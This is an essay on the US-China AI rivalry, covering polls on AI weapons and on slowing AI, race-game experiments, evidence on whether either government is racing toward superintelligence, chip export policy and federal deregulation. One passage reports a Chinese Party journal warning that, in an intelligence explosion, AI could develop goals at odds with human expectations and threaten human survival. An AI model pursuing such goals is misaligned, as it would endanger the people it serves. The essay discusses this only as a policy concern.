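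In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) repeated the game in August 2026 with seven language models as the players and extended it to races with up to five companies. Models that chose Unsafe about equally often could still react quite differently to an opponent's moves or to their own position. Adding competitors had no consistent effect. Models could recall the rules well but still lose track of the race or miscalculate what a move was worth. Changing only how they had to give their answers sometimes changed their choices. Researchers would have to solve these problems before using language models as stand-ins for national leaders.

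### When another country builds AI weapons

Surveys come closer to the rivalry between states because their questions are about countries and weapons instead of companies and points. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit organisation, asked 3,128 American adults about weapons that use AI. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* reports that 39% supported developing them and 48% were opposed. If another country was developing them, support rose to 53%, and strong support rose from 12% to 25%. Despite the headline, the question did not name China, so the poll cannot show whether Americans react more strongly to China than to other countries.

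Brookings, a think tank, had found much the same in August 2018, when it surveyed 2,000 adult internet users. 30% wanted AI developed for warfare, but 45% did if adversaries were already developing it. Opposition fell from 39% to 25%, while the share who were unsure hardly changed. Brookings asked the same people both questions, one after the other. That can exaggerate the effect, because a second question that differs only by mentioning an adversary can prompt people to reconsider their answer.

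People can also support developing a weapon without supporting its use. Morning Consult (2026) polled 1,976 American adults in February for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another think tank. It found that 49% wanted the United States to research AI-controlled weapons without deploying them, and only 21% favoured deploying them. Many people who come to support AI weapons because a rival is making progress may want their country to hold the technology in reserve, which would be much less risky than deploying it.

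Researchers have argued for a decade about what it means when answers change like this. Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, studied American attitudes to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. He gave some respondents reasons to think that the weapons were necessary, for example that they would protect US troops or work better than the alternatives. Support was higher among these people than among those who had heard no such reasons. Horowitz concluded that opposition to the weapons depended on context, and that it was too early to say that they offended the public conscience. (The Martens Clause, a provision of the laws of war, appeals to "the dictates of the public conscience" where treaties are silent.)

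Charli Carpenter, a political scientist whose own survey had found widespread opposition, objected that Horowitz had in effect asked people to set their consciences aside, because he asked only about what was useful and not about what they thought was right. His respondents heard about military advantages but not about civilians who might be killed by mistake.

Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that most people know little about such weapons and form their views during a public debate, from arguments made by politicians and campaigners. He argued that a survey that includes those arguments can show how opinion might change. He accepted that people would probably turn against the weapons if told that they performed worse than other weapons. He had not tested this because Carpenter had already shown that most people initially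 opposed them.

Horowitz's method suits the question of what a public would tolerate during a race, because an official who wants a new weapon will certainly bring up the rival. Horowitz later said that moral qualms disappear once adversaries are developing and deploying the technology, according to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Carpenter's objection is a reason not to read too much into the higher figure. People can accept a weapon as necessary and still think it wrong, and they might stop supporting it after the first news report of a massacre by mistake.

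### Rivals, allies and enemies

*AI on the Battlefield?*, by DiGiuseppe and colleagues, tested whether news about other countries changes people's views on lethal autonomous weapons. The survey of 2,500 Americans gave the news to some respondents and withheld it from others. Support rose when people learned that rivals were already developing such weapons, and also when they learned that allies were.

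Fear alone does not easily explain the result for allies, because the United States does not need autonomous weapons to defend itself against its friends. Perhaps people take any foreign programme as a sign that the weapons work or are becoming normal. Some may think the weapons are coming anyway and refusing to build them would achieve nothing. If so, part of the increase in the Gallup and Brookings polls may also have little to do with feeling threatened.

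DiGiuseppe and colleagues also asked about global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield, and competition from other countries made no difference to the answers. People who want their own country to keep up can apparently also want an agreement that would make keeping up unnecessary. This fits a stag hunt, in which players race only because they expect the other side to race. A politician who cites public support for AI weapons as a reason to reject arms control is therefore misreading that support.

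A later experiment seems at first to conflict with the earlier evidence. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues surveyed people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied what respondents heard about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Information about the risk had similar effects in all four countries, but the enemy's identity had no significant effect.

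The two experiments are compatible because they tested different things. Rosendorf and colleagues varied which enemy the weapons would be used against, but not whether that enemy was building autonomous weapons of its own. Their result suggests that people do not set aside their worries about mistakes just because the opponent is a hostile state. People may care more about what the other country is building than about which country it is.

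### Does distrust of China raise support for military AI?

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) put a similar question to a much larger group, surveying 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Taiwan. The survey, conducted in January 2026, asked how appropriate people found six military uses of AI. The mildest was finding enemy supply routes in satellite images, and the most extreme was a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

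This last use was the least popular in every country, but the average answer fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom. Support dropped most when a system could kill and no person supervised it. It dropped less for systems that could not kill, such as drones that jam enemy communications. Among the restraints a government might give up in a race, the public therefore seems to care especially about human control over killing.

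Jungherr and colleagues found no link between distrust of China and support for military AI in the United States or in any of the other eight countries. We would expect a link in the United States if fear of China were behind Americans' support. Distrust of Russia was linked to higher support in Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, so their method can detect this kind of link. But they asked whether China behaves responsibly in the world, and someone can think that it behaves badly without believing that its AI is catching up. Also, if nearly all Americans distrust China, there would be too few who trust it to make a comparison.

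Support for the military use of AI depended most on how people felt about AI in general. Support was 0.45 points higher for each extra point people gave AI's benefits to society on a seven-point scale, and 0.17 points higher for each extra point of willingness to use military force.

People who saw greater risks in AI were also slightly more supportive, by about 0.10 for each point, although Jungherr and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggest that a security dilemma may explain this. Someone who thinks AI is powerful and dangerous, and expects other countries to use it in war, may conclude that their own army needs it too. Another possibility is that such people regard AI as important, for good and for ill. Either explanation would fit the survey results. The survey's measure of risk also combined job losses and the manipulation of voters with loss of control and threats to humanity's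 survival, so the result is weak evidence about fear of catastrophe in particular.

If the security dilemma is the right explanation, better evidence of danger may not make governments more careful. A warning that AI could be catastrophic also implies that AI is powerful, and some of those who hear it may become more eager to have it as a weapon.

In the experiment by Rosendorf and colleagues, Chinese respondents supported autonomous weapons more than Americans, Brazilians or Germans did. Jungherr and colleagues also found relatively high support for military AI in China and Taiwan. These comparisons are rough because people in different countries may use the same scale differently. Neither study tested whether Chinese support rises when people learn of American progress, so nearly all the evidence about how people react to a rival's progress is about Americans.

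### Slowing down when China is in the question

Weapons are an unusual case because people can easily picture the danger of facing an enemy who has a weapon they lack. When pollsters ask about AI in general, most people prefer caution. In a 2025 poll reported by Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23% wanted fast development, even if it led to mistakes. The question did not mention China.

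A December 2025 Fox News poll asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between a careful approach that would manage the risks to the United States and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that eight in ten chose the careful approach, so mentioning China did not produce a majority for speed. Because this poll and the previous one used different questions and samples, they cannot show that mentioning China had no effect.

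A survey question can also state the possible downside of caution. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that most American voters in an April 2026 survey preferred stricter rules for AI even if the United States might lose its lead. This poll comes closer than the others to measuring whether people would accept the consequences of restraint. But it doesn't specify what losing the lead would mean, so respondents could have imagined anything from fewer jobs in California to defeat in a war.

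The America's New Majority Project asked respondents the same question before and after having them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. The share who wanted policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 percentage points to 33%.

| Poll | What people supported | No rival mentioned | Rival mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings, 2018 | Developing AI for warfare | 30% | 45% |
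| Gallup, 2025, in Axios | Developing AI-enabled weapons | 39% | 53% |
| America's New Majority Project | Developing AI as quickly as possible | 19% | 33% |

In each poll, mentioning a rival raised support by 14 or 15 points. The similarity may be a coincidence, as the questions were quite different. The political effect of such a shift depends on where opinion starts. In the Gallup poll, support for AI weapons rose from a minority to a majority. In the America's New Majority Project's poll, those who wanted the fastest possible development were still outnumbered by the 50% who preferred limits on AI even after thinking about China.

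By autumn 2026 AI's dangers were much more prominent in the news, and company heads were themselves calling for a slowdown. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. (People could rate both goals as highly as they liked, so the poll did not force them to choose.)

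About three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans, and Republicans gave more weight to competition with China. But many people in both parties wanted to keep AI under human control. In 2024 Time had already reported similar views in polls by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. In those polls, 82% preferred to slow AI development, and about 75% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans wanted American policy to stop AI from quickly reaching superhuman abilities.

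These people's calm does not seem to come from a belief that their country is safely ahead. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), based on a June survey, reports that most Americans see China as more advanced than the United States in AI, and that another 33% were not sure which country was ahead. Most tests of AI models put the United States ahead by several months, so the race is probably going better for the United States than the public thinks.

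Americans care who leads in AI. According to Gallup, 85% agreed in 2025 that countries were already competing for the most advanced AI, and 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. More thought the country was falling behind (22%) than pulling ahead (12%). RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* also reports that Americans care strongly about keeping an edge over China. Surveys that word the question differently find less concern, and in Pew's only 43% called US leadership extremely or very important. Although most of Gallup's respondents considered a US lead important, they still preferred to keep rules for safety and security, even if AI developed more slowly.

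So a large part of the American public believes that a rival is close or even ahead, and would like to win, but does not want to take more risks to do so. Some may doubt that coming second would hurt them much. Others may fear an accident more than they fear China, or suspect that companies are using China as an excuse. One teacher in Utah told the Los Angeles Times that she could not see why the United States had to do something just because China was doing it. Pollsters seldom ask for people's reasons, so the polls cannot show which of these is most common.

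People who seldom think about AI may also choose whichever answer sounds more responsible, since telling a pollster that AI should develop carefully has no consequences for them. Few of them have had to picture a specific loss, such as a Chinese system that could shut down American power stations. They might answer differently in a crisis, if the rival had an obvious advantage and an official told them there was no time for tests.

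### From the public to national leaders

Public opinion can affect policy even if leaders think differently. Experiments on other questions of war and peace have found that politicians and officers change their views somewhat when they learn what the public thinks. In a democracy, a government that takes unpopular risks may also lose votes.

Polls are a poor guide to what either government will do. President Trump opposes slowing AI down because he fears that China would gain an advantage, even though most Americans want a slower pace and 67% disapprove of how he has handled AI. China's leaders do not face competitive elections. The polls do show, however, that American leaders would have public support for more caution.

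Ordinary respondents are an unreliable guide to how leaders think, and the error could run in either direction. A president already knows which weapons other countries are building, so a sentence about a foreign programme should sway a leader less than it sways the people in these experiments. But a leader would also take the blame for falling behind, hears regularly from officials whose job is to watch for threats from China, and may have secret intelligence that is alarming or wrong. Those pressures could make leaders accept more risk than the public would.

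The laboratory finding most likely to apply to leaders is that people copy an opponent's recklessness. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that players in many other repeated games also tend to copy an opponent's last move, so the habit does not seem limited to their participants. Governments also watch each other closely and often match what they see. But the two players in the game saw each other's exact moves after every round. American officials must guess how much testing a Chinese developer has skipped, so they could easily copy recklessness they had only imagined.

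The Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* describes a survey experiment that a researcher ran in October 2023 at the US war colleges in Carlisle and Newport, where experienced officers study. The experiment varied how the armed forces would use an AI system, for what purpose and with what oversight, and measured whether officers would be willing to work with it. Their answers help show whether an army would accept such systems, but trusting a machine on the battlefield is different from accepting a national risk because a rival is close.

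Simulation exercises come closest to the real decision. In one called Intelligence Rising, participants play governments and companies developing AI, and deal with one another as the technology advances. A game like this can include things a poll leaves out, such as secrecy, bargaining, bad advice and a disaster that harms every side. Players can also discover options nobody had thought of.

It is much harder to learn from such a game how a close rival affects people's judgement. Each session turns out differently, the organisers decide how dangerous the imagined AI is, and players may take risks they would avoid if real lives were at stake. To isolate that effect, organisers would have to run the same scenario many times with experienced officials, put the rival three months behind in some sessions and three years behind in others, and record how much risk players accepted before they stopped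 to test.

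## Are the United States and China racing to build superintelligence?

The United States and China compete in AI, but the public evidence does not show both governments racing to build superintelligence. Several American companies are trying to build AGI, which many researchers expect to lead to superintelligence soon afterwards. China's government has focused mostly on spreading AI through the economy. But some Chinese companies are more ambitious, and by November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal was discussing an "intelligence explosion".

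Testing sets a country back less in a contest over everyday use of AI than in a race to build superintelligence, so an American government that misread China's aims could take unnecessary risks.

### What would count as evidence

Five kinds of evidence help to tell a race to superintelligence from a contest over AI's everyday use.

| Evidence | Race to superintelligence | Contest over everyday use |
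|---|---|---|
| Stated goals | A target or date for AGI or superintelligence | Targets for adoption, growth and exports |
| Spending | Huge sums for training a few leading models | Money spread across many industries |
| Secrecy | Leading models kept private, researchers closely guarded | Models published or sold as widely as possible |
| Computing power | The best chips pooled for training | Chips spread among firms that run existing models |
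| Sacrifices | Export income or other goals given up for speed | Little given up for the sake of the best model |

Stated goals are the easiest evidence to find and to fake. A government can announce an ambition it never funds, and it would not announce a secret project. Spending and computing power are harder to hide, but a country may train few large models simply because it cannot buy enough chips. How a government uses its chips is therefore more informative than how many it has. What it gives up to build the best model is also useful evidence, because it shows how much the government wants that model compared with other things it values.

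### The case that China is not racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of advanced AI, thinks there is a race to AGI, but that American companies are mostly racing each other. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his remark that "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win". Rendall and colleagues quote the claim that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

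Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was near, that the leadership had not made it a national target, and that there was no sign of a giant state project to build it. The government wanted AI to help move the economy away from low-cost exports, and it was promoting adoption through a programme called AI+. They accept that the two countries are rivals in AI but deny that China is racing to AGI.

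Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the AI+ plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It also reports that China's state planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which changed whole economies without giving one country permanent control. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so an official who uses it may mean something fairly modest. One of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors wrote the article, so it is not an independent check on him.

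Chinese companies also spend far less than American ones. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. By itself, this gap is weak evidence that China is not racing, since a company that cannot buy enough advanced chips has less to spend money on. Transformer also found no concerted attempt by the government to bring China's computing power under central control. This is better evidence, because a country short of chips would have an especially strong reason to pool them if it wanted to reach superintelligence first.

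Rendall and colleagues point out that AI development has nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download. It would be strange for the Chinese government to allow this if it thought those models were about to bring it world dominance. But publishing helps companies that are behind win customers, and Beijing could stop it if the models became more valuable.

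China may be planning to win on applications of AI rather than on the most advanced models. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 blog post from Astral Codex Ten, describes this strategy, which some observers call "fast follow". China would spend about ten years catching up in chip production. Until then, it would accept models one or two years behind the best American ones, and use smuggled chips and copied techniques to stop the gap from growing. It would build good-enough AI into robots, drones and factories, while the United States used its better models to answer questions.

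This plan works only if a lead of a year or two in AI models is not enough to win outright. A government that expected superintelligence would not accept being that far behind, because its robots and drones might be useless against a superintelligent opponent. The post concludes that the Chinese do not really believe in superintelligence, apart from a few people such as Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek.

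The post's description of the race comes mostly from private conversations, but China's strengths and policies fit it well. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that more than half of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024 went to China, and that the government aims to integrate AI across 90% of the economy by 2030. Business Standard's *Beyond AI* describes a parallel push to produce chips and chipmaking equipment domestically.

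However, a country that badly wanted superintelligence but lacked chips might behave in much the same way. The two explanations will be easier to tell apart if China's chip supply improves. If the government then concentrates the new chips on a few enormous training runs, the shortage will look like the reason for its earlier patience.

### Signs of higher ambitions

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Some Chinese companies also talk about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The writer's impression is that Chinese AI companies have begun to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence.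 If that is right, a company could work hard on AGI without expecting the winner to dominate the world.

The Chinese government's language is ambitious too. Its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, published in March 2026, promises to "seize the commanding heights of science and technological development", as reported in CNA's *China's new five-year plan calls for AI throughout its economy, tech breakthroughs*. The government also promised "hyper-scale" computing clusters and AI agents that work with minimal human guidance. VandeHei counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, over five times as many as in the previous one, and computing power has its own chapter. Unlike the AI+ plan, the five-year plan mentions AGI, but only to say that China will explore its "development paths".

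In late September China's science minister, Yin Hejun, listed platforms for "AI scientists" among his priorities, according to *China Unveils Massive '15th Five-Year Plan' Strategy* (2026). An AI that could do AI research might lead to superintelligence. But the list also included synthetic biology, materials research and nuclear fusion, so he may have meant tools to help chemists and physicists.

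The Chinese state also supports AI development. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Bank of China announcement of a 1 trillion yuan investment (about $140 billion) and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. Of this evidence, the travel advice most resembles the secrecy of a wartime project, although a government might give such advice just to protect commercial secrets. The size of the investment is weak evidence of an effort to build superintelligence unless we know how much of the money pays for training leading models.

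Other Chinese sources suggest that AGI is one interest among many. According to ECNS's *AI push moves innovation into everyday life* (2026), the Party Central Committee's recommendations for the five-year plan listed the industries it expected to drive future growth as quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, 6G and "embodied" AI (AI in robots and other machines). People's Daily Online's *中国、AIの発展速度と応用規模で世界をリード* (2026) reports that on 3 November the state planning body claimed that China led the world in the speed of AI's development and the scale of its use, and promised to expand AI+. Officials who believe this claim have less reason to cut corners than officials who think they are losing.

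Two weeks later, *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs. Only two months earlier, VandeHei had written that China did not worry much about "humanity-ending rogue AI" and that its leaders mainly feared AI turning against the regime.

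The article makes it harder to argue that nobody near the top of the Party takes superintelligence seriously. It presents an intelligence explosion as a danger, which could be a reason to hold back, but a government that believes one is possible might also want to be the first to control it. The article does not call for slowing down, and it may reflect the journal's views more than official policy. Chinese thinking may be changing, so descriptions of it from 2025 may be out of date.

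### Is Washington racing?

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the clearest American call for a race. It recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, a reference to the wartime project that built the atomic bomb. In January 2025 *The Manhattan Trap* judged that the idea had so far had little influence on military or industrial policy. Most American politicians still wanted a general lead in technology over China, not a crash programme to build superintelligence.

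Some well-known supporters of competition with China also opposed a Manhattan Project for AGI. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told President Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". Two months later he joined Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety in opposing such a project. They feared that China would retaliate, perhaps with a cyberattack, according to Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*.

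The Biden administration probably came closer to racing for AGI than the Trump administration has. Transformer reports that important Biden officials feared the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance, and that they used chip controls to keep China from getting there first. The Trump administration talks about racing at least as much. Its 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) quotes its claim that victory is "imperative" for the United States and its allies. But several Trump officials have had a different race in mind. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that winning meant getting the world to run on American technology.

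The administration's chip policy fits that second kind of race better. In April 2025 it banned Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market and used to run trained models. That December it approved sales of the H200 to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. A government would be unlikely to sell its rival computing power for a share of the proceeds if it were convinced that this power would decide who reached superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues take the H200 decision as a sign that Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race.

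The amounts involved in such decisions can be large. Before the H200 approval, Astral Codex Ten cited estimates by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026:

| Assumption about American chips | US additions compared with China's |
|---|---|
| No exports and no smuggling | 31 times as much |
| No exports, smuggling at the usual rate | 10 times as much |
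| Sales of an advanced chip then under discussion | About twice as much |

These estimates were not for the H200 deal, whose effect depends on how many chips Nvidia sells and on what conditions, but they show that a single export decision could matter far more than most safety rules. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the main American safety bills of 2025 would add about 1% to the cost of training a model. If American companies had ten times as much computing power as China, that added cost would reduce their advantage to about 9.9 times.

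Sacks argues in reply that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have an incentive to make its own. Phenomenal World (2025) describes the wider policy as a move from withholding chips to exporting an American "stack" of chips, data storage and models. If a government wants its technology used everywhere, selling chips is a way of competing. Astral Codex Ten objects that China is determined to make its own chips regardless of what it can buy, and that American companies cannot use the chips that Nvidia sells to China. This objection is strong if the two countries are competing to build the most capable model, but weaker if they are competing for a share of the world market.

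Other decisions suggest that superintelligence has not been the government's first priority. The bureau that fights chip smuggling has about $50 million a year to do so, according to Astral Codex Ten, while Meta reportedly offered individual researchers as much as $1 billion. Rendall and colleagues recount that in early 2025 the administration's cost-cutting drive targeted all probationary federal employees, including most of the government's AI staff.

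On spending, secrecy and computing power, private companies look much more like competitors in a race to superintelligence than either government does. They are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and the most capable companies increasingly keep their best systems to themselves for a time. The historian Niall Ferguson sees two races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers, and calls both "barely controlled" (Ferguson, 2026). He may well be right about both, but the race between the superpowers is not necessarily a race to superintelligence.

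### How a mistaken belief could make itself true

A race can begin even if neither government wants one. In the earlier stag hunt with a 20% risk of catastrophe, for example, each side gets 0 if both hold back and −180 if both race. If only one side races, it gets −100 and its rival gets −260.

If American officials think there is a probability x that China is racing, then racing is worth −100 − 80x to them and holding back is worth −260x. Racing is better when x is more than 5/9, or about 56%. If they put the probability at 60%, they race, even if China has been holding back the whole time. China can then see that the United States is racing, and does better by racing too (−180) than by holding back (−260). The Americans can cite China's response as proof that they were right, but both sides end up much worse off than if they had both held back.

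The mistake matters less if both sides think the risk is small, because the game is then a prisoner's dilemma and each side races regardless of what it believes about the other. Better information about China would then do little to prevent a race.

In practice the process would be slower and harder to notice. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an essay by Edemilson Paraná in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, describes it as a kind of technological security dilemma. American chip controls push China towards self-reliance. Washington then sees China's progress as a reason for tighter controls and faster development. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* calls the same pattern a "snowball effect" and warns that a cornered China might look for leverage elsewhere, including in the Taiwan Strait.

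Race talk can also weaken the people in each country who argue for caution. Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *Beyond the AI Race* that such talk makes cooperation look like a concession and defensive steps look like attacks. At a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, Transformer reports, a Chinese participant complained that the American plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance", made it very hard to argue for safety measures in China.

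Paul Triolo, who writes about technology and US-China relations, thinks the prophecy is already coming true. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, his mid-2025 article in The Cairo Review, argues that Washington cannot hold Chinese AI back by controlling chips and that trying is doing the United States serious harm. He puts the disruption to chip companies at hundreds of billions of dollars, and China has retaliated by restricting exports of minerals that other industries need. He also thinks the policy blocks any worldwide agreement on AI safety, which would need China's participation.

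Triolo most fears that one side will act because it thinks the other is about to win. If Beijing believed that American companies were close to AGI and depended on chips made in Taiwan, it might take action against Taiwan that it would not otherwise have considered, even if the companies were not actually close.

His case against the controls is less complete than his case about the danger, because he doesn't estimate how strong Chinese AI would be without them. Astral Codex Ten attributes most of the American lead to better chips. The controls may have slowed China and also made it more determined to catch up. But China already wanted its own chip industry before 2022, so the controls cannot explain all of its effort to catch up.

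The evidence for a security dilemma over chips is therefore fairly good, but nobody has shown that it has turned into a race to superintelligence. A larger chip industry would give China the means to join one, though. An American victory might also start a race instead of ending it. Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, asks what the United States would do next if it reached AGI a year or two before China. Its success would be the best possible evidence that AGI was worth having, and China could then try to catch up.

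### The missile gap

The United States has raced to close an imaginary gap before. In the late 1950s, defence officials and hawkish politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Lovely recounts in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that the claim helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a huge military build-up. The build-up continued even after new intelligence showed that the United States was far ahead.

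Lovely sees a similar pattern beginning in AI, where alarming claims about a rival get attention while sceptics are ignored. The comparison is a useful warning that a mistake may be corrected too late to undo the policies based on it. But it fails in at least three ways.

In the 1950s, Americans were wrong about what weapons the Soviet Union had. China's AI models do exist, and on most tests they are only months behind American models. If Americans are wrong now, they are wrong about what China wants, which spy satellites can't reveal.

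A country's intentions can also change much faster than its stock of missiles. The Soviet Union could not have built hundreds of missiles within a week of an American speech, but China's leaders could decide fairly quickly to give their best chips to one laboratory. The belief that China is racing to build superintelligence could therefore have been false in 2025 and become true by 2027, partly because of what the United States did in between.

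The third difference is that only governments buy long-range missiles. American companies would build large AI models even if China gave up, because people pay to use them. Proof that China was not racing would remove one reason for haste, but American companies would still be competing with each other.

### Who gains from the race story?

Many people who warn about China stand to profit if they are believed. Scale AI and the defence company Palantir argued for more military spending on AI to counter China, and won large Pentagon contracts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the free world's survival depended on beating China to AGI. He then started a fund, now said to manage over $1.5 billion, that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. OpenAI's proposals for the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including to support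 looser copyright rules. Transformer collected these cases, and AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* likewise calls the race story a critical asset for American AI companies.

The story of a race may still be true even if the companies telling it benefit from it. Politicians with nothing to sell can use it too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes senators from both parties, Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell, each saying that America had to beat China or wanted to do so.

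Claims that China is racing to build superintelligence are worth checking when the people making them stand to benefit. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. An official who looked into the claim later concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch".

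Astral Codex Ten points out that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules say the rules would help China, yet support selling it advanced chips. This selective use of the argument is also suspicious, because people whose main concern was the size of the American lead would worry more about the chips.

The sceptics have interests too. Nvidia calls export controls misguided and would earn more without them. Beijing Review is a Chinese state publication, and the Chinese government wants the controls lifted, so it benefits when Americans believe that China is not racing. Transformer discloses that its main funder also paid for work at two think tanks that helped shape the Biden administration's thinking on China, which makes its criticism of that thinking somewhat more credible. Evidence that is hard to fake, such as where a country's best chips go, is a better guide than what anyone on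 either side says about the race.

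## How has the rivalry affected decisions to slow or regulate AI?

American officials often cite competition with China when they reject limits on AI, and the argument has probably made binding federal limits less likely. But American states and China have both adopted binding AI rules despite the rivalry, and most of the federal decisions that officials justify by citing China also have domestic causes.

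People who cite the rivalry to oppose AI rules usually argue that if the United States slows down, China will win. This argument is strongest against rules that cause long delays. Waiting six months for a licence could use up most of the American lead, while publishing a safety plan takes some paperwork but causes hardly any delay. Politicians often use the argument against both kinds of rule.

### Federal deregulation since 2025

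On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked an order by President Biden that had required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Six months later the administration published its AI Action Plan, which told federal agencies to find and remove rules that hold back AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding the state AI-related funds. The administration's stated reason was the AI race, and Rendall and colleagues quote its promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning it.

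Dislike of regulation explains these decisions at least as well as rivalry with China does. The Republican Party promised in its 2024 platform to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, which it said hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. That passage did not mention China. Trump revoked the order a week before DeepSeek's R1 shook stock markets, so he was not reacting to the market drop.

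The Action Plan also included some safety measures. The administration promised research into how AI systems work and how to control them, and government tests of leading models for national security risks. Measures like these slow developers only slightly, so a government can adopt them and still believe it is racing.

### The fight over state laws

In spring 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz and other supporters said that a patchwork of state rules would help China. Despite this argument, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, and Cruz voted with the majority. Some senators cared more about their states' power to protect children and artists.

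Trump tried again to override state AI laws in December 2025, this time with an executive order. According to Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*, it directs the Justice Department to challenge the laws in court and asks David Sacks to prepare a single federal law to replace them. The order refers to a race with adversaries, but Trump also gave reasons in it that are unrelated to China. He objected to the cost of following fifty different sets of rules, and to a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination that he thought could force models to give false answers. AI companies also wanted relief from state laws, and OpenAI had asked for it in its proposals for the Action Plan.

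States still passed their own AI laws. California's, passed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, about a week after Trump's order, and it takes effect in January 2027. Congress has also passed at least one AI law, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

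None of these laws limits how fast a company may develop its models, which helps to explain why they passed. Even a government that badly wants to win the race has little reason to refuse rules that barely slow its companies. State politicians also answer to voters who worry about AI, and nobody will blame the governor of New York if China takes the lead. The laws are therefore good evidence that the rivalry does not block all regulation, but weak evidence that American politicians would accept a rule that delayed AI development by months.

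### Anthropic's weaker promise to pause

AI companies apply the same reasoning to each other. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. It rewrote that policy in February 2026. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

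This looks like a smaller version of the three-month case, except that Anthropic's closest competitors are American. OpenAI and Google are much closer to it than any Chinese company is. If Anthropic were seven months ahead of DeepSeek and level with OpenAI, the new policy would not require it to pause, even if every Chinese laboratory closed. China could affect the decision only if Anthropic first pulled well ahead of its American competitors.

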